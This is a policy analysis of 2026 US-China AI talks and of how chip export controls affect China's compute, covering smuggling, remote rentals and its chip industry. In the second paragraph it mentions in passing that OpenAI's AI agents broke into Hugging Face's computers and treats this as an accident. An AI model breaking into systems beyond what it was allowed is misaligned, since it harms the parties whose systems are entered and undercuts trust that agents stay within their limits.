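*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first session of the dialogue they had agreed to in Beijing, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in late September. At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs (*'Under human control'*, The Business Times, 2026). The summit produced a commitment to continue the dialogue and a channel for incidents involving AI. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington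 and Moscow. However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other.

Even a vague channel could be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the channel does not slow development. As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead.

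The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

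Bessent described the most specific result when he told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying this applies to "any military decisions", but in the same sentence he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". The difference matters because armed forces already use automated systems for many small decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

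| Summit in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Fact sheet omits AI; Bessent speaks of a dialogue | Account of the talks omits AI; spokesman confirms the dialogue on 19 May |
| Washington, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November; channel for incidents | Dialogue in November; communication mechanism for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent says humans must take part in major military decisions | Coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control; no specific mechanism |

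On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump maintained the United States' opposition to global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump could still accept a hotline or a promise about weapons, since neither restricts American developers. A verified limit on training would restrict them, and he has shown no interest in one.

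### Do chip controls get in the way?

Export controls could obstruct an agreement by angering Beijing so much that it refuses to talk, or by making it suspect that any safety limit is another attempt to hold China back. Abiri reads China's policy papers as already warning against any framework that might restrict its progress in AI. Controls could also obstruct an agreement more slowly, by pushing China towards chips that American companies cannot track.

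The November summit tests the first possibility. Washington issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

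So a new export control does not automatically end talks, though Beijing has broken off talks over other grievances. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

This case doesn't prove that controls do no harm. Xi was hosting a summit that both sides had planned months earlier, and he had strong reasons to keep Trump friendly. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a spiral of further controls and that Trump was Xi's "best option". On that reading, the rule may have made Xi more eager to talk. Nobody knows what the leaders would have agreed to without the rule, and what they did agree to required very little of either country. Beijing might respond differently to a request to inspect its data centres.

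Export controls may even help the US and China reach an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that an agreement is easier to verify when few countries have large amounts of compute, and export controls keep that number down. Controls also give Washington something to trade, as when it allowed sales of the H20 chip in exchange for progress on rare earths.

A longer record of the dialogue would provide better evidence. If Beijing regularly postponed sessions or sent lower-ranking officials after new controls, but not at other times, that would suggest the controls were to blame. The AsiaOne and Straits Times reports on Shenzhen do not mention the session due in November. It would also help to know what Chinese negotiators ask for. If they offered to accept inspectors in return for chips, Belfield's approach would look much more promising. If they refused inspectors whatever Washington offered,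 the controls would not be the main obstacle.

Washington could run a small trial by offering newer chips to one Chinese data centre on condition that inspectors could monitor how it used them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026, when Congress may be about to vote on tighter curbs.

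## Do the controls limit the compute China can use?

An inspector checking an AI agreement would first need to know how many chips China has. In 2026 outsiders could only estimate the number, and their central figures ranged from 2.8 million chips in April to perhaps 6 million in November. Chinese developers can use legally imported chips, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. American controls affect all four sources but have worked much better on some than on others.

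Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the speed of Nvidia's H100, so a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5. The unit doesn't account for memory, so it undervalues the H20. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives the fullest breakdown. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, estimated that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

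| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and estimates of Huawei's output |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | Press investigations, an indictment and a simulation |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known projects abroad, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones |

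Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of this total. If Zakaria is right, China got slightly more compute by getting around the controls than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

### Legal imports and Chinese chips

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. The H20 accounts for about half of the 460,000, and the H800, which the US government allowed for only a year, accounts for another quarter.

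Zakaria left out the H200 because nobody had confirmed any deliveries by April. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told a House committee that "very few" had shipped, according to SCMP's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent had received some by August, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter suggests deliveries of around 64,000 chips, which would add about 14% to China's legal imports.

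Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese factories. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others supply the rest. The main doubt about this estimate is whether all these chips perform as advertised, since it relies on their published speeds.

Chinese AI chip production is small by American standards. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, generously assumed that Huawei would produce two million AI chips in 2026, and still put its output at only 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Epoch AI expects less than 4%.

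### How to estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and be sold in China, so the researchers estimated the flow at both points. To estimate how many chips left supply chains, they added up the publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from one American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators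 and reporters detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000 chips. Selling such chips is legal in China, so reporters could find dealers through online marketplaces and interview them. The published figure is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

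The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. The researchers based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If the 530,000 figure assumes a rate of 25%, roughly 130,000 chips were detected. The total would then be 1.3 million at a rate of 10% and about 165,000 at 80%.

Zakaria's lower estimate builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. His simulation first gave 240,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. When the Supermicro case became public, he raised it to 312,000. Another large indictment could change the estimates as much.

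China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, since two countries' customs records often disagree for innocent reasons.

Smuggled chips are also less useful than the same number of legally bought chips, because Nvidia will not service them. That is a nuisance for someone with a few servers, but a serious risk for anyone who needs thousands of chips to run in sync for months.

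### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips gives a company the use of a working data centre, and until November 2026 it usually broke no American law. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, which it could not legally import, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese customers had also reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts.

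The Institute for Progress, which estimates that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, expects a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, gives the underlying numbers. China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, of which it rents 1 million, and the institute expects 8.8 million in 2027, of which it would rent 2.8 million:

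1 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 22%  2.8 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 32%

"A quarter" is therefore slightly too high. The institute was urging Washington to restrict these rentals when it published the study, so its forecast for 2027 presumably doesn't account for the November rule.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents, a range that shows how little outsiders know. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper figure starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, chips whose owners do not rent them out, and compute set aside for the leading American developers. It assumes that China rents everything that remains. King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower figure, but as far as she knows, cloud companies do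 not share their totals with the US government.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published on 24 November 2026, estimates that China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is a fifth of its compute, which implies a total of around 6 million. In April, ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third, but it has since built a new model. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese ones, so they make up a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models.

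Three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. By ChinaTalk's count, sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for another 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

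The November rule should be easier to enforce than a ban on smuggling because so much capacity is in so few places. But its exemption for recommender systems could undermine it. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one customer, which has a popular short-video platform and is probably ByteDance. The rule exempts ranking videos but not training a language model, and the same chips can be used for both, so BIS would have to find out how the customer was using them. ChinaTalk also reads the rule as leaving out data centres in the United States, which would still let a Chinese company rent capacity in Virginia, but it expects BIS to clarify this.

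The delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres probably doesn't rule out large training runs on rented chips. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the engineers only have to send instructions and collect results. Zakaria thought the delay probably did rule out such runs, but one of his readers disagreed. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle than the delay.

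Some evidence also suggests that Chinese developers train this way. The Carnegie Endowment says Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a social media post that he had found signs of Blackwell chips in recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, but his method doesn't show whether the chips were rented or smuggled.

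### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company the Commerce Department blacklisted on 23 November 2026, may have been a source of both kinds. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Most of the missing chips seem to be Blackwells, so they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They might have gone to China, or they might be in storage or at a site Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

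The 86,000 chips that Nvidia did find could also have served Chinese companies. Before November 2026, Megaspeed could rent them out without moving them, and American enforcement focused mostly on where chips went. Checking the serial numbers in a Malaysian data centre would not have shown whether the people using the chips were in China.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. That may not have cut off its supply, because Megaspeed reportedly also bought from Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. ChinaTalk puts Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips at $7.5 billion or more. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

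The blacklisting came 17 months after Nvidia's decision. It hinders new shipments to Megaspeed but does not recover chips that are already missing. The November rule covers the rented chips if officials can find out who the customers are.

### The total, and the American lead

ChinaTalk also tried to check Zakaria's total by estimating how much compute China needs. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese AI services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. He assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which means 431,000 of them, and added 128,000 for training. He then divided the result, about 558,000, by 20%, his guess at the share of all China's chips that are working at any moment:

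558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million

This matches Zakaria's figure almost exactly, but the match is weak support because the result depends heavily on the assumed 20% share. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to count idle time twice, because his 558,000 already includes idle chips. If he had applied the 20% only to chips in use, including a yearly average of about 34,000 for training, his result would have been roughly 1.4 million.

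The later totals of 4.6 million and about 6 million are higher partly because China kept adding chips during 2026. They also come from different models, so the increase since April does not measure growth.

Estimates of the American lead vary even more, mainly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | About 7 to 1 |
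| Institute for Progress | Compute for training AI | About 16 to 1 |
| King | Compute that each country's companies own, projected for 2026 | More than 20 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Chips produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 1, up to 49 to 1 |

The American lead is larger when chips are counted by owner rather than by location, because American companies own many chips in other countries. Neither measure counts the compute Chinese developers rent abroad toward China's total. The largest ratio comes from an Institute for Progress estimate of the compute each country would get from one year's chip production if the controls worked perfectly.

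The 16 to 1 ratio of US to Chinese compute is more believable as a comparison of training compute than of all AI compute. If it covered all AI compute and China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about 74 million, more than three times what the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. Commentators still often quote the ratio as if it covered all AI compute, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* does.

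### Official figures and the chips in Hong Kong

China's official total rose from 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026 to 2,592 at the end of September, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report. One use for the figure is to judge how much the H200s in Hong Kong would matter. CNA puts the stockpile at about 600,000 chips, and each performs about 0.99 quadrillion operations a second (0.99 petaFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers. A thousand petaFLOPS make one EFLOPS, so together they would supply

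600,000 × 0.99 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 590 EFLOPS

590 ÷ 2,185 ≈ 27%

If Beijing let all the chips in and data centres had the power to run them, China's reported computing capacity for June would rise by more than a quarter.

This assumes that the official total counts 16-bit operations, which Xinhua does not specify. If it counts 8-bit operations, which an H200 performs twice as fast, the stockpile would come to nearly 1,190 EFLOPS, or 54% of the June total. If officials add up whatever speed each manufacturer advertises, outsiders could not work out the share.

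Excluding the rented chips, Zakaria found about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The official total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, which equals 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones. The 16-bit reading fits Zakaria's count much better, but the official total may leave out smuggled chips, which would make the comparison less reliable.

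In another Chinese estimate, Inspur and the research company IDC projected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, an increase of 87.9%, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. This estimate uses different accounting from the official total, which had already passed that figure by the end of September.

### What Chinese developers report

Chinese companies rarely discuss their chip supplies in detail, but their disclosures point to a shortage. Tencent blamed a lack of chips for spending less than it had planned in 2025. Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

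Moonshot's pause is modest evidence by itself, because any company with a popular product can run out of servers for a while. Prices are stronger evidence. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a server with Blackwell chips, and the price of H200 servers had tripled within a year.

Chinese AI companies use less compute than American ones partly because they have less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Even without export controls, a company like Zhipu could not have bought as many chips as Anthropic.

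RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) points out that the shortage also forces companies to choose between building better models now and preparing for tighter sanctions later. Many are doing some of both. In a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey, Chinese technology executives expected to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30%, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026). Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee said most people would privately agree that access to Nvidia was ideal.

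Developers have reasons to misstate how much compute they use. Corvino suspects that Chinese companies understate theirs, because a low number makes them look efficient and attracts less attention from American regulators. He therefore added 50% to the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model. A company that trains on smuggled chips has an even stronger reason not to disclose its compute.

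### How tightly the controls bind

The controls have left Chinese developers with much less compute than they want, and the shortage limits the largest training runs most. China says it has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each, enough to train strong models. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

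Smaller jobs are much harder to prevent, because a buyer can probably get a few hundred advanced chips from a dealer or rent them abroad within the November limit.

The effect of the new rule on remote access depends heavily on enforcement. ChinaTalk measures that effect by how much later China's compute for frontier training would reach a given level. For every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month, so BIS would have to stop roughly half to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. Chinese models would probably fall behind by less than China's compute, since their developers can also learn from American models.

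Washington and Beijing are both responsible for the shortage. In November 2026 Beijing was keeping out enough H200s to raise China's official capacity by more than a quarter. It evidently thinks Chinese developers can manage without these chips for now, or cares more about China's own chip industry.

Records of who uses the data centres in Johor would narrow the estimates most. The November rule requires exporters to keep such records, so BIS could soon know far more about remote access than anyone does today. A full inventory of Megaspeed's chips would show how many went missing. China could make its own total clearer by stating which number format it uses and whether it counts foreign chips.

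Prices could help show which government's policy is causing the shortage. If Beijing released the chips held in Hong Kong and the price of an H200 server fell from $900,000 back towards $300,000, China's own import limits would have caused much of the shortage. If the price hardly moved, the American controls would be the more likely cause.

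## Do the controls slow or speed up China's chip industry?

A shortage of Nvidia chips hurts Chinese model developers but helps any Chinese company that can sell them a substitute. Critics of the controls, including Jensen Huang, say Washington has given Huawei a protected home market and will end up with a stronger rival. Supporters reply that Huawei can't meet that market's demand, because Washington also withholds the chipmaking machines and memory Huawei needs.

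CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists three goals of the October 2022 rules: to keep China from getting high-end chips, the tools for designing and making them, and the Western components that Chinese companies would need to build such tools themselves. Keeping out foreign chips increases demand for Chinese ones, but the restrictions on tools and components limit how many chips Chinese factories can make.

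Imagine that Chinese companies buy 3 million AI chips a year, 2 million from Nvidia and 1 million from Huawei. If Nvidia has to leave and Huawei can make 3 million, Huawei's sales triple and it has far more money to develop its next chip. If Huawei can make only 1.2 million, it sells a fifth more chips, and the other 1.8 million orders go unfilled, which leads to waiting lists and higher prices. Huawei earns more per chip, but it can use the extra money to make more chips only if someone sells it the equipment.

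In 2026 Chinese chipmakers did not have enough capacity to meet demand. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that the company could not meet demand even in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, expects a severe shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

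### How much is the protected market worth?

SMIC used 68.1% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2023 and 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, when its quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes most of this growth to export controls, because Chinese AI companies can't take their orders to TSMC and no other Chinese factory mass-produces 7-nanometre chips.

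The controls probably contributed less to SMIC's growth than that, because the worldwide AI boom would have given the company a good year anyway. Zhao told analysts that shipments grew mainly because of chips other than CPUs and GPUs, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Power-management chips and parts for optical links, for example, were scarce. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, does not mass-produce 7-nanometre chips, yet it reported running at 102.8% of capacity. TSMC was reportedly raising its prices too.

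Cambricon, which designs AI chips, is a clearer example of the protected market. ByteDance reportedly ordered 200,000 of its chips in early 2025, and Cambricon then made its first profit, according to Caixin's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China’s Five-Year Plan* (2025). Its revenue more than doubled again in the first half of 2026, to 6 billion yuan (about $890 million). ByteDance would probably not have placed such a large order if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

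Figures for the Chinese share of the market mostly come from people with a commercial interest in them. Huang said in October 2025 that the controls had cut Nvidia's share from 95% to zero, while he was campaigning against them. Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. He used Huawei's own data and gave no sales figures, and nobody has independently verified the claim, as Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes. He may well be right, but Nvidia's legal sales in China were very small at the time.

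Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts that the Chinese share of computing power will be 46% in the coming year, but it based this figure on the spending plans of 60 executives, so the actual share could be quite different.

### How many AI chips can SMIC make?

SMIC could process about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, as Global Times reported. SMIC counts in eight-inch equivalents. A twelve-inch wafer, the size used for advanced chips, has 2.25 times the area, so the total comes to

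1,120,000 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 498,000 twelve-inch wafers

Most of this capacity makes older kinds of chips, so the total doesn't show how many AI chips China can produce. Fifteen Chinese AI chip companies are competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Huawei also needs that capacity for its phone processors.

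Rhodium Group's estimate of how many Ascend chips this capacity could produce in 2027 depends on the share of 7-nanometre capacity used for them and on the yield, which is the share of chips that work. China could make enough processors for about 1.2 million Ascends with a quarter of the capacity and the lowest yield Rhodium considered, or for more than 6 million with half the capacity and a 50% yield.

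Doubling the share of capacity would only raise 1.2 million to 2.4 million, so the rest of the difference has to come from yield. If total capacity is the same in both cases, the low estimate assumes a yield of roughly

50% × 2.4 ÷ 6 = 20%

The range is wide because outsiders don't know SMIC's yields. If each chip is as fast as an Ascend 950, which is about half as fast as an H100, production in 2027 would add the equivalent of between 600,000 and 3 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that China had the equivalent of around 6 million H100s in November 2026, including rented chips, so production in 2027 would increase its compute by between a tenth and a half.

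Nvidia produces far more computing power than Huawei. It shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year through the third quarter of 2025, and a Blackwell B200 calculates about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950.

SMIC also runs a 5-nanometre-class process without extreme ultraviolet machines, according to Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada*. Finer patterns still reduce its yield, and TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their advanced capacity to 2 nanometres.

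### Memory

Every finished Ascend also needs high-bandwidth memory, and China makes very little of it. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent version, to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20% to 30% of its stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

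CXMT is doing very well with ordinary memory. It has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its gross margin on its main business was 85% in the first half of 2026. This probably gives it less commercial reason to use wafers for high-bandwidth memory, which is hard to make and mostly turns out defective. Its share prospectus lists no high-bandwidth memory project, though the company is building a plant in Shanghai to package such memory.

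Huawei says it has designed its own high-bandwidth memory, but has not disclosed who makes it. The table compares the memory speeds given in *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) with the 8 terabytes a second of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip.

| Huawei chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Compared with B300 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 20% | In use |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | 50% | In use |
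| Ascend 960 | 9.6 | 120% | First version planned for early 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 14.4 | 180% | Planned for 2028 |

According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei has brought the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, but it admits that supply can't keep up with demand. The 960 will also compete with Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, so its advantage over the B300 will matter less than it appears to in the table.

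Huawei's newest memory design may be hard to produce in quantity. Its supplier bonds five whole wafers on top of each other, so it can't discard faulty chips before stacking them. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work, the share of stacks with five good layers is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

The supplier may be able to repair some of the rest. The 950PR's specification lists 128 gigabytes of an earlier Huawei memory, but the card on which Huawei sells the chip has 112. Faulty memory could be one reason for the difference.

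### Chipmaking machines

The controls on equipment have also given Chinese toolmakers a protected market. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market, but the top five Chinese toolmakers' sales rose by about 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, while those of the top five foreign suppliers fell by about 5%. By the end of 2025, the Chinese company Naura had overtaken Tokyo Electron and the American firm KLA to become China's third-largest supplier of chipmaking tools, excluding lithography.

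The fall in foreign toolmakers' sales to China is weaker evidence than the rise in Chinese toolmakers' sales. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that Chinese chipmakers had bought foreign machines early, ahead of further controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, predicted that these purchases would soon drop because the buyers had more equipment than they could install.

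Lithography is the weakest part of China's chip industry. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading maker of lithography machines, showed a model of its next dry machine and said that units already in use in Chinese factories had helped process more than 10 million wafers. Dry machines are useful for older chips, but to make 7-nanometre chips SMIC relies on foreign immersion machines, which print finer lines through a film of water. In 2015 Chinese planners aimed to make immersion machines domestically before 2025.

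Huawei is also looking for ways to do without better machines. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* distinguishes between designing out American technology, by finding another supplier, and designing around it, by inventing something that makes it unnecessary. Huawei's LogicFolding, a new way of arranging a processor's circuits, is an attempt to design around it. Huawei says LogicFolding raised transistor density by 53.5% in its latest phone chip, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, and the company aims to rival the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. A phone chip is much smaller than an AI processor, so a method that works for phone chips may not work for AI processors.

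### Did the controls cause the push for self-reliance?

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 export controls. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. China set up its state chip fund in 2014, and the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, published in September 2015, set targets for each kind of chipmaking machine. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* reports that when CSIS asked a senior American official to rate China's effort before the controls on a scale of one to ten, the official said it was "already an eleven".

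For decades, Chinese officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were better. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls gave companies their own reason to switch, since their foreign supply might be cut off.

That fear began before 2022. In April 2018 Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips, which alarmed companies across China. The memory maker YMTC started a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its factories, though no significant American control applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full-time.

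Funding, procurement and customers' behaviour have all changed since 2022, but not equally:

- **Funding:** Beijing has activated a third round of the state chip fund, worth $47.5 billion. It continues an existing policy on a large scale.
- **Procurement:** The government wants Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of silicon wafers in 2026, and state telecom companies have placed large orders for Huawei's AI processors.
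- **Customers:** ByteDance has bought Cambricon's chips in bulk. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and has released software that makes them easier for other developers to use.

The change among customers is the best evidence for the argument that the controls speed up China's chip industry, since subsidies alone don't get a weak chip's faults found and fixed. Xu's sales pitch is that Huawei's chips are slower than foreign ones, but Washington can't stop their delivery.

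Research spending fits the argument less well. CSIS found that spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. But the figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish theirs, and much of the new effort may have gone into Huawei.

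Huawei's central role has a drawback, because rival designers may hesitate to rely on suppliers it influences. American Affairs reports that the company now steers large parts of China's chip supply chain and that other firms are wary of it.

### What happened to companies under controls

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the US Entity List with unlisted companies in the same industries between 2012 and 2024. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that mostly serves the US government. If a listed company's sales fell by 10% while similar companies' sales grew by 20%, their method would attribute the whole difference to the listing.

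On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020. The economists found no significant effect on profit or solvency.

These effects are very large, but they may not apply to the whole chip industry. The sample covers only 12% of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list, and it spans many industries. The economists left out companies with less than three years of data after listing, so they may have missed some that collapsed, which would make the true damage worse. On the other hand, a listed company can move business to a new affiliate that the data don't cover. An unlisted Chinese rival may also pick up the lost orders, in which case the listed company shrinks but the Chinese industry doesn't. The method would count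 the rival's gain as further damage.

Other economists have found that controls make Chinese companies innovate more. Liu and colleagues (2024), cited by Albertson and colleagues, found that exposure to a 2007 American rule on exports with military uses raised Chinese companies' research spending by about 50% and increased their patents. Several studies of the Entity List report more patents and higher research spending as a share of revenue.

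Higher research intensity can be misleading. If revenue falls by 58% and research spending doesn't change, intensity rises to

1 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2.4 times

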